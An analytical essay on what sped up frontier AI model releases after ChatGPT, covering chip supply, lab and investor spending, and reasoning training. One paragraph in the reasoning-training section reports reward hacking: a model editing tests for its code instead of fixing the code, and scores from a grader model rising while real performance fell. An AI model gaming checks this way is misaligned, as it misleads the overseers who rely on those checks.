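Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s between July and September and another 32,000 by the end of the year. Few buyers can have ordered those chips because of ChatGPT.

The H100 also accounts for a good part of the surge. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, the number of chips Nvidia sold rose 2.7-fold and the average computing power of each chip rose 2.2-fold, so the total computing power sold rose nearly sixfold. The H100 was coming whether or not OpenAI launched ChatGPT, although Nvidia's customers might have switched to it more slowly if demand had been weaker.

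Another way to separate growth already under way from extra growth is to extend the old trend. If Nvidia's quarterly sales of computing power had grown from their late 2022 level at the older rate of 2.3-fold a year, the company would have sold about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2023. It actually sold about 1.1 million. By this estimate, each kind of growth accounted for roughly half of that year's new capacity.

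That split is very rough. ChatGPT's share may be larger than half, because sales were flat in 2022 and might not have returned to the old trend without it. But some of the extra sales would have come anyway, since GPT-4 was due in March 2023 and would have impressed buyers on its own.

The extra chips also arrived slowly. Sales in the first quarter after ChatGPT were only 19% higher than in the quarter before, and they did not double until the spring. Nvidia records sales when it delivers chips, not when customers order them, and a chip factory can't fill new orders within weeks. The main obstacle in 2023 was advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its fast memory. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of Nvidia's chips, blamed the shortage on packaging and expected it to last about a year and a half.

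Rental prices fit that account. The hourly price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 by 2024, as one would expect if supply was catching up.

Buyers then have to install the chips, which Epoch AI assumes takes between six weeks and six months from the time of sale. The cloud company CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in 2025. Chips that Nvidia sold in the spring of 2023 therefore probably started running between that summer and the end of the year. If training took three months, and post-training and testing took some months more, the first models to benefit are unlikely to have come out before early 2024.

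This fits the release record, since no lab improved on GPT-4 until February 2024. But it doesn't favour chips over competition as the explanation, because some of the chips were a response to ChatGPT.

### How chips shorten a training run

The time needed to train a model follows from a simple formula:

training time = total operations / (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed used)

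The last term is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same relationship to estimate what training runs cost.

Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An A100 chip can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 25,000 of them working at 33% of that speed would finish a run of this size in 90 days. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 100,000 of them at 40% would finish it in just under six days. Training is about 15 times faster in the second case because there are four times as many chips, each is about three times as fast, and each runs slightly closer to its full speed.

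Labs could not do this soon after ChatGPT's release. According to Epoch AI, the largest single data centre did not reach 100,000 H100-equivalents until September 2024. Training GPT-4 on 16,000 H100s, the number Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, would have taken about 37 days.

Even cutting GPT-4's main training run from 90 days to six would have shortened the 33-month gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 by only 84 days, or about 8%. OpenAI spent the great majority of that period on other work, such as research, post-training and safety testing, and faster chips would have sped up only some of it.

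### Bigger models instead of faster ones

Labs also usually use new chips for larger training runs rather than to repeat old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a lab's computing power grows fourfold while its training runs grow fivefold, each run takes 25% longer than the year before.

Developers were using more and more computing to train AI models long before ChatGPT. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger supercomputers. For most of that time, developers used the extra chips to train bigger models, and the gaps between OpenAI's numbered models grew longer.

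Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Those chips could have repeated GPT-4's training run in six to 15 days, but OpenAI used them to train a far larger model, and the run took at least as long as GPT-4's. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4. On 200,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, that would take about 73 days.

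According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less computing in its final training than GPT-4.5 did, even though OpenAI had more chips by then. Epoch AI thinks a larger run would have taken longer, and OpenAI probably didn't want to wait because of strong market pressure. This is an outsider's inference, not OpenAI's own account. If it is right, OpenAI could use its extra chips to build a bigger model or to release one earlier, and competition helped push it towards the earlier release.

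### What labs do with the rest of their chips

The final training run, which produces the model a lab releases, uses a small share of the lab's computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of that went to final training runs. They found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public. The OpenAI figures are less reliable because they come from investor documents that included projections for the end of the year.

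Most of the rest went to experiments, to generating training data and to models that OpenAI never released. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining that a lab wants to be sure it has the method right before it commits to a long and expensive run. A lab with more chips can test more methods at once, so it may reach that point sooner. Chips probably shorten development more this way than by speeding up final runs, but researchers can't run two experiments at once if they need the result of the first to design the second. They also need time to think of experiments and interpret the results.

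Labs also need chips to serve their users. The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic have divided their spending on computing. Epoch AI compiled the 2024 and 2025 figures mostly from press reports. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's stock-market filing, as described in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

| Lab and period | Total | Research and development | Serving users |
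|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Most | Less than a third |

Serving users took a much larger share of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2025 than in 2024. If its chips were divided like its spending, the computing power available to its researchers grew about threefold that year, from roughly 290,000 to 870,000 H100-equivalents, while the total grew 4.5-fold. ChatGPT's success brought in money for chips, but serving its users also took up many of them.

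### Running several projects at once

More chips can shorten the gap between releases by letting a lab develop more models at once, even if each model takes as long to develop as before. If a lab takes a hypothetical 300 days to develop each model and works on three at a time, with staggered starts, it can release one every 100 days. If it works on nine at a time, it can release one every 33 days. A fall from 100 days to 33 is close to the actual fall in OpenAI's average gap between 2024 and 2026. Whatever the development time, working on three times as many models cuts the gap to a third.

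OpenAI has enough chips to train several models at once. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with computing power equal to a million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. OpenAI's managers have also described working on several versions of its models in parallel.

Bigger models take more computing to develop, so a lab can release fewer of them with the same chips. The number of releases a year equals the computing a lab spends on development that year divided by the computing it spends on each release. By Segreto's count, OpenAI released models twice as often in 2025 as in 2024. Its development computing roughly tripled, so the amount per release rose only about 1.5-fold. If the amount per release had instead grown fivefold, as is usual for frontier training runs, OpenAI would have had to release models about 40% less often than in 2024.

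OpenAI's faster pace thus depended both on having more computing power and on increasing the computing behind each release less steeply than labs used to. Chips explain only the first. The second might be due to competition, or to training methods that let OpenAI build several releases on one expensive base model.

### How far chips explain the speed-up

OpenAI needed more chips than it had in 2023 to release models as often as it did in 2024 and 2025. At the end of 2023 it had about 103,000 H100-equivalents. With only those, training GPT-4.5 would have used between 39% and 97% of its computing power for three to five months, leaving little for GPT-4o, the first reasoning models and a rapidly growing number of users.

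A shortage of chips is a weaker explanation for the slow first year after GPT-4. The 25,000 A100s in the GPT-4 calculation are equivalent to about 7,900 H100s, so by the end of 2023 OpenAI's chips could have handled about 13 such runs at once. Much of that capacity was new and much of it was serving users, but OpenAI probably still had enough to train another model of GPT-4's size in 2023. It first needed time and experiments to learn how to make a better one.

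Google's experience also suggests that more chips aren't enough to speed up releases. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Google DeepMind's computing power rose from 420,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.58 million a year later, nearly as fast as OpenAI's, but Google's releases slowed in 2026. The estimates for Google are very uncertain, with a range of 214,000 to 775,000 for the end of 2024, because Google doesn't disclose how much of its computing goes to DeepMind.

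Chip supply has almost no effect on the exact date a lab launches a finished model, unless the model is waiting for servers, in which case a delivery of chips can bring the launch forward. OpenAI's chip supply did not change enough in early December 2025 to explain why it would move GPT-5.2 forward by a week or two, and no hardware delivery explains why GPT-4o came out the day before Google's conference.

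## Whether investment caused the speed-up or followed it

Labs needed investors to pay for more chips, so the growth in computing power depended on investment. Microsoft was already preparing its $10 billion investment in OpenAI in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, though the usual account is that the money followed ChatGPT. *ChatGPT changed the world*, a third-anniversary article in Quartz, lists the investment among the events after the launch. The largest sums did come later, in 2025 and 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to release models faster.

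### Investment before and after ChatGPT

The table below combines two kinds of spending. Figures for private investment, mostly venture capital, come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Figures for capital spending by the largest technology companies, most of which goes on data centres, come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The 2026 capital spending figure comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which adds up the latest forecasts from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

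| Year | Private investment in AI | Capital spending by the largest technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $58 billion | – |
| 2020 | $74 billion | $97 billion |
| 2021 | $145 billion | $131 billion |
| 2022 | $113 billion | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $104 billion | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $151 billion | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $345 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | – | $720–740 billion (forecast) |

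Neither kind of spending rose in the year after ChatGPT's release. Private investment peaked in 2021, fell for two years, and barely passed its 2021 peak in 2024.

The private total covers all AI, including self-driving cars and medical software, so it doesn't show the large shift towards companies like OpenAI. The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* reported that start-ups in generative AI, which produces text, images or code, raised $2.7 billion in 110 deals in 2022. *Competition in the Age of Generative AI* (Song, 2024) gives nearly $22 billion in more than 400 deals for 2023. The two figures may use different definitions, and Microsoft's $10 billion could make up almost half of the 2023 total. But one big investor can't explain why the number of deals also roughly quadrupled.

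The companies' capital spending grew by 28% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that rate they would have spent about $797 billion from 2023 to 2025, and they actually spent $811 billion. Their spending was below the old trend in 2023 and 2024 and well above it in 2025. Two years of growth, both during the pandemic, are a poor basis for a trend. Still, if the data-centre boom began in November 2022, the delay before total spending rose above the trend needs an explanation.

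The delay differed between companies. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* shows that Microsoft's capital spending rose by 45% in 2023, while Amazon's cloud business and Meta cut theirs. Google's stayed roughly flat until 2024, more than a year after its "code red". Nvidia's sales of computing power still rose almost sixfold in 2023, probably because the big companies bought AI chips instead of other equipment and smaller buyers joined in.

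The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their businesses brought in that quarter. The research firm CreditSights estimates that AI accounts for about 75% of the year's total, according to Silicon Canals.

### What labs had raised before ChatGPT

The main investments in OpenAI and Anthropic show a much sharper break than the totals do.

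| Date | Lab | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion, from Microsoft |
| March 2021 | OpenAI | Up to $2 billion, from Microsoft |
| May 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | $580 million |
| January 2023 | OpenAI | Up to $10 billion, from Microsoft |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion |
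| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | About $81 billion, from its public offering |

The March 2026 figure comes from Your AI Reference (2026), a news aggregator, and the mid-2026 figure from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The Associated Press reported the last figure in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was about 40 times as large as everything Microsoft had committed before ChatGPT.

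Court documents from Musk's lawsuit describe the Microsoft deals in unusual detail. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of them and reported that Microsoft turned down a costly computing deal with OpenAI in 2017, and that its executives were still unimpressed in early 2018. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". By June 2019, Scott had studied how far ahead Google was in training models and wrote in an email that he had become "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest.

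Microsoft agreed to the second investment, of up to $2 billion, in March 2021 and kept it secret until January 2023. The third took most of 2022 to arrange. In April, Nadella warned colleagues by email that OpenAI could do to Microsoft what Microsoft had done to IBM, GeekWire reported from the trial. (IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in the 1980s, and Microsoft outgrew IBM.) Negotiations began that summer. On 20 October, newspapers reported "advanced talks", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). Documents for investors gave a target of closing the deal by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Microsoft in talks to invest $10 billion in ChatGPT-owner OpenAI* (2023).

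Even the size of Microsoft's investment seems to have been discussed before ChatGPT's release. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in notes from 2022 that the company's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft needed to see that figure to justify its next investment, which could reach $10 billion.

OpenAI missed the target badly. The documents that Kahn saw projected less than $30 million for the year. Microsoft invested anyway, perhaps because ChatGPT made the missed target seem unimportant, or perhaps because the target was never a strict condition. ChatGPT may therefore have saved the deal or improved its terms for OpenAI, but it wasn't why Microsoft first considered investing.

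A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which came up in the trial, mentions a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. The memo was probably describing the cap on Microsoft's profit, because Kahn had reported at the time that the contract allowed Microsoft to earn at most $92 billion. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* instead treats the figure as a projection, which could suggest that ChatGPT had raised Microsoft's hopes.

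Microsoft had also built large computing clusters for OpenAI before January 2023. Nadella testified that the company couldn't afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it took scarce computing power away from its own AI teams.

### How long money takes to become a model

Investment can lead to more releases in several ways, some far slower than others. The table gives rough estimates of how long each takes, assuming that a lab needs about three months to train a model and at least as long for post-training and testing.

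| Use of the money | Delay before it affects releases | Earliest effect of money from January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a lab to launch something it has finished | Days or weeks | February 2023 |
| Giving the lab chips that are already running | Six months | Summer 2023 |
| Buying and installing new chips | About a year, longer in a shortage | Early 2024 |
| Hiring a team to develop another model in parallel | A year or more | 2024 |
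| Building a data centre | Often two years or more | 2025 |
| Founding a new lab | Two to three years to reach the frontier | 2025 or 2026 |

The last estimate is based on Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and first took the lead in early 2024. New labs shorten only the pooled gap, unless they push the older labs to work faster. Investors are still funding new labs. Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, raised $2 billion in July 2025.

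Microsoft's $10 billion therefore can't have paid for the models of spring 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven weeks after the deal but had finished training it the previous August, using money from 2019 and 2021. Altman put the training cost at about $100 million, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*, so the secret $2 billion would have covered it many times over. The new money could have contributed to GPT-4 Turbo's improvement in April 2024 and to GPT-4o a month later. Both dates fit the time needed to buy chips, install them and train a model.

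Anthropic's early history shows that funding alone does not always lead to a release. By the summer of 2022 the company had raised about $700 million and trained Claude, but it held the model back because it was worried about an arms race. It released Claude only after ChatGPT had removed that reason for waiting. This is a single case, and a less worried lab might have released the model at once.

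Much of the money announced since 2025 can't have affected releases yet. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle for computing power, signed in September 2025, starts only in 2027. Meta has agreed to put up a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease from 2029 and 2028 respectively. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. Plans also slip, as when Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late.

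A lab's spending on rented computing takes effect sooner. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Most of Anthropic's computing budget now goes to research and development, so the increase pays for many more experiments and parallel projects than the company could run three years ago.

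Investor pressure is the quickest way for investment to speed up releases, because it needs no new hardware. It started well before ChatGPT. Former employees told Kahn that after Microsoft's first investment, OpenAI came under growing pressure to concentrate on language models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, acknowledged a new expectation that the company would make something useful. OpenAI expanded its sales team because of the $100 million target.

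That pressure might have contributed to the launch of ChatGPT, since OpenAI was raising money at the time. OpenAI says the timing was a coincidence. A free chatbot was also an odd way to pursue a revenue target, and accounts of the launch suggest that OpenAI was motivated by fear of a rival.

After ChatGPT's launch, customer demand and investor pressure both gave OpenAI reasons to release a paid version quickly. In mid-January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and added that "sooner is best". Altman was in a hurry because OpenAI had run out of capacity. It soon had 6 million daily users, the most it could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The paid version, released on 1 February, was a new way to charge for an existing model, so it shows that pressure can speed up a product but not that it can speed up the development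 of a model.

### Which caused which

Investment and releases have risen together since 2023, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Money could have paid for faster releases, impressive releases could have attracted the money, or better technology could have produced both.

The correlation also depends on the assumed delay between investment and its effect on releases. Private AI investment rose by 45% in 2024 and by 128% in 2025. By Segreto's figures, OpenAI doubled its release rate in 2025 and increased it by about half in 2026. If investment takes a year to affect releases, the smaller rise in investment came before the larger rise in releases, which counts against investment as the main cause. If the effect is immediate, the two fit well, because both roughly doubled in 2025. With so few years of data, an analyst could support either conclusion by choosing the delay. Dates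 and investors' stated reasons are more useful, because they can show what investors knew when they decided.

General market conditions explain some of the pattern. Private AI investment first peaked in 2021, when US interest rates were near zero, and fell in 2022 and 2023 as rates rose steeply. But higher rates should have reduced funding for generative AI too, and that funding grew about eightfold in 2023, so something specific to generative AI must have attracted investors.

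Big companies' savings also made the boom easier to finance. S&P Global (2026) found that the cash held by S&P 500 companies peaked in 2021 at 3.3 times their yearly capital spending, and that they have since drawn it down, partly to pay for the build-out. But the companies had the most to spare three years before spending surged, so they must have had some other reason to start.

ChatGPT seems the obvious reason venture capital firms put money into generative AI in 2023, but investors had noticed the field earlier. In September 2022, the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that generative AI could create "trillions of dollars of economic value", and image generators like Stable Diffusion were already popular. After ChatGPT came out, Kahn described a "feeding frenzy" among venture capital firms. They were competing to buy shares from OpenAI's staff and founders, so their money went to the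 sellers and didn't pay for new chips or researchers. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and yearly figures can't separate its effect from ChatGPT's.

Microsoft's reasons are clearer because its executives wrote them down before anyone knew the outcome. They feared Google in 2019 and dependence on OpenAI in 2022. MediaPost's *Microsoft In Advanced Talks To Give OpenAI More Funding* also reported that a new deal could keep OpenAI's business away from Amazon and Google. Musk's lawyers chose which documents to present and wanted to show that Microsoft was after money, so the record may leave out nobler motives. Even so, the emails are strong evidence that competition between cloud companies, which had begun by 2019, drew investment into AI before ChatGPT.

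Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud industry, has offered two explanations for the growth in data centres. Its chief analyst told CIO Dive that growth had been especially strong since ChatGPT's launch, when "AI fever took hold". The firm's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* instead stresses revenue, which had grown by an average of 18% a year over two years in businesses such as cloud computing, search and social media.

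Current revenue can't fully explain the companies' capital spending. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which is based on company filings, shows that this spending has grown more than twice as fast as revenue since 2021. The companies must also be spending because they expect future sales or fear falling behind. Pichai has said that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". A company in a race would reason this way, although chief executives also say such things to reassure shareholders who are worried about the cost.

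The labs' own revenue matters more for the investments of 2026. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year by early 2026, according to Stanford HAI. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's annual rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion by the time of its $65 billion funding round. Investors in that round could judge Anthropic by its sales from models it had already released. For these two labs, the money raised in 2026 was largely a result of the faster releases, and most of its effect on releases is still to come.

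## Whether reasoning training made new models quicker to produce

Money and chips let a lab develop more models at once. A lab can also release models faster by doing less work on each one. Reasoning training makes this possible because it improves a model the lab has already pre-trained. It probably shortened the gaps between releases from early 2025, most clearly at Anthropic, but it arrived too late to explain the burst of releases in the spring of 2024. Competition also helped spread reasoning training.

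### How reasoning training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in unusual detail. DeepSeek started with V3, a model it had already pre-trained, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each question, working through the problem before giving an answer. A simple program then scored the attempts, comparing final answers in mathematics with the correct ones and running code on test cases.

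The training software then compared each attempt with the whole group of 16:

advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the model to make the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. The adjusted model then tries new questions, and the cycle repeats.

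Developers don't show the model how to reason during this training. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 training steps, and its score on a US high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it went back more often to correct its mistakes.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on thousands of readable examples and then applied reasoning training. It then trained on about 800,000 more examples and ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

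### What a lab saves by reusing a model

The main reinforcement-learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days in total. DeepSeek put their cost at $294,000, including some of the training data but not the earlier experiments on a smaller model. DeepSeek said training V3 cost about $6 million, about 20 times as much, and Amodei accepted that figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek released R1 about a month after V3.

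The more releases a lab makes from each base model (a model that has only been through pre-training), the more time it saves per release. Suppose a lab needs 12 months to prepare and pre-train a base model, and three months for each round of reasoning training and testing. If it pre-trains a new base model for every release, each release takes 15 months. If it makes n releases from each base model, the average is 12/n + 3 months per release, which is nine months when n is two and six months when n is four. A lab that pre-trains its next base model while it is still improving the old one can release a model every three months.

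Labs do reuse their models this way. According to Patel and AJ's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, and DeepSeek kept training R1 after its release and then published a better version. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that training o1 further on programming raised its rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1,673 to 1,807.

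Reasoning training also lets a lab use a smaller base model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that a lab can cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new techniques would produce a model as good as an earlier one that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

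A training run that needs a tenth of the computing takes a tenth of the time on the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run took 90 to 165 days, so a tenfold reduction would shorten it to between nine and 17 days. The tenfold figure is rough, and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

These savings are largest when a lab has done little reasoning training. In early 2025, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Labs had typically used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training, so they could increase post-training many times over at little cost. But Epoch AI cited one estimate that the computing for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would catch up with pre-training in eight months, and further increases would be expensive. In September 2025, Epoch AI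 therefore expected the growth to last little more than another year.

### What slows reasoning training down

A model writes its attempts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is slow. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that writing attempts took 49% of training time in one test and 58% in another with longer answers. Earlier studies they reviewed put the share at 70% to more than 90%. In *TAILROLL* (2026), the chips generating the attempts sat idle for 17% to 57% of this phase, because chips that finished early had to wait for the longest attempts.

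The waiting added up for DeepSeek, which needed 650 rounds of generation to train R1-Zero. Each round produced 8,192 attempts, enough for 16 adjustments. Training took 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round, including the adjustments. *SortedRL* (2026) reports a similar 15 to 20 minutes for one round of generation with a much smaller reasoning model.

More chips can't remove this delay. *DORA* (2026) explains that the speed of a chip's memory limits how fast a model writes, so extra computing power doesn't shorten the longest attempts. For most of R1-Zero's training, an attempt could run to 32,768 tokens. At a hypothetical 50 tokens a second, an attempt of that length would take 11 minutes, and 650 rounds that long would take five days. A lab can start the next round before the slowest attempts finish, but the model then learns partly from an older version's attempts, and the lab has to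 correct for the difference.

The delay grows as labs train models on longer tasks. Patel and AJ note that tasks in which a model operates a computer often last several hours, which slows every round of training.

Labs also need tasks whose answers they can check. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Noam Brown gave the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which is hard to solve but easy to check. Essays and business strategies have no single right answer. Labs can have a second model grade them against a list of criteria, but this grading is less reliable.

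A model may also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests for its code instead of fixing the code. When DeepSeek used a second model to score helpfulness, R1's scores kept rising while its results in programming contests got worse. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final round of reinforcement learning.

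The questions also have to be the right difficulty. If all 16 attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. As the model improves, the lab needs harder questions. The Chinese company Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of training its Qwen model, but had to select them carefully. Patel and AJ report that labs hire people with doctorates to write questions, and that reinforcement learning needs much larger engineering teams than pre-training does. A 12-day training run may follow months of preparation.

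### From o1 to o3

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December, 99 days later. Jason Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the progress from o1 to o3 had taken only three months, compared with one to two years for a new model under pre-training. His colleague Nat McAleese attributed o3's strength to further reinforcement learning.

Wei's figure for pre-training is reasonable, at least for GPT-4.5. In an OpenAI podcast from April 2025, a member of the GPT-4.5 team said the project had begun about two years earlier, according to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. OpenAI had released the model that February.

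The three-month figure is more doubtful because it runs from a release to an announcement. People could use o1-preview on the day OpenAI announced it, but in December OpenAI only showed o3's test results. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reported that public access would start with the smaller o3-mini in late January. The full o3 came out on 16 April 2025, about seven months (216 days) after o1-preview.

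Sceptics also objected that announcement dates don't show when OpenAI started work on o3. OpenAI's launch post for o1-preview supports this objection, because it included scores for the full o1, which came out in December, and for the version with extra programming training. OpenAI therefore already had two better models when it released o1-preview, and it may have begun work on o3 as well.

Rumours of an OpenAI reasoning project, first called Q* and later Strawberry, had circulated since November 2023. If OpenAI already had something as good as o1 by then and finished o3 in December 2024, the step from o1 to o3 took 13 months, which is within Wei's range for pre-training. The actual time was probably shorter, because an early prototype may have been much weaker than o1. One of Kahn's sources also said that Altman wanted to release o1 almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it, which would mean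 OpenAI finished it much closer to September 2024.

It is also unclear whether o3 needed a new base model. Interconnects thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had scaled up the same method, but it also suspected a larger base model. If the base model was larger, Wei's comparison leaves out the time OpenAI spent pre-training it. A commenter in *Fine-tune base model on synthetic long CoT problem solving examples* pointed out that o3-mini's knowledge ends in late 2023, like that of GPT-4o and o1. This weakly suggests that OpenAI reused a base model, but it may not apply to the full o3.

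OpenAI could produce o3 quickly because it had already done the hard research for o1. Brown described years of work before o1, much of it unsuccessful. Hunter Lightman, another member of the team, had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics.

After o1, OpenAI's clear improvements kept coming about four months apart until the end of 2025. If reasoning training had sped up OpenAI as much as Wei suggested, they should have become more frequent sooner. OpenAI released more models in 2025, but the extra ones were small improvements or no improvement at all.

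### Whether progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful test of whether reasoning models sped up progress. It used four measures of what models can do.

| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results from many benchmarks | Yes |
| Time horizon, from the research group METR | How long a task takes a person, for tasks that a model completes half the time | Yes |
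| Combined mathematics index | Results from several mathematics tests | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, meaning steady progress. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line that could include a bend if the data supported one. The other five curved upwards with varying steepness, and the most extreme reached infinity at a fixed date.

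A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early data and checked its predictions for the following six months. It then added the next data point and repeated the test. It also prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in a value for every day so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

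The two separate lines gave the best predictions overall on the three measures where progress sped up. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves predicted individual measures about as well, so the study is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that the change came exactly when reasoning models appeared.

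On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this is because labs had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three measures that sped up focus on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. This is what one would expect if reasoning training caused the acceleration, but it also means progress in other areas may not have sped up.

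At about the same time, labs also let models use more computing power when answering questions, and OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled during 2024. The study can't separate the effects of these changes from that of reasoning training.

The study also measures models' ability, not their release dates. If a lab released a model each time its ability improved by a fixed amount, progress two to three times as fast would cut the time between releases to between a half and a third of what it was. The time between releases at OpenAI and Anthropic fell by about that much between 2024 and 2026, but neither lab's own progress sped up to the same degree.

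Anthropic's yearly gain on Epoch AI's index rose from 11 points to 18. If each new model had improved on the last by the same number of points, this would have shortened the gaps between Anthropic's releases by about 40%, but they shrank by much more. OpenAI's yearly gain ended only slightly higher than it began. Faster progress can therefore explain a good part of Anthropic's shorter gaps but very little of OpenAI's in 2026.

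### Faster releases before o1

The best available model changed four times between February and June 2024, before any lab had released a reasoning model. Labs must have had ways other than reasoning training to produce better models quickly.

AI developers could also produce new models by repeating ordinary post-training on the same base model. OpenAI had worked this way before ChatGPT, which was a further-trained version of GPT-3, and it later updated GPT-4o many times.

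Another was distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek made six small reasoning models by training existing Alibaba and Meta models on the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1. The new models outperformed the ordinary versions of the same models. Distillation quickly produces models that are cheap to run, so it can add to the number of releases. It is less useful for producing a new best model, because it requires a stronger model to supply the answers.

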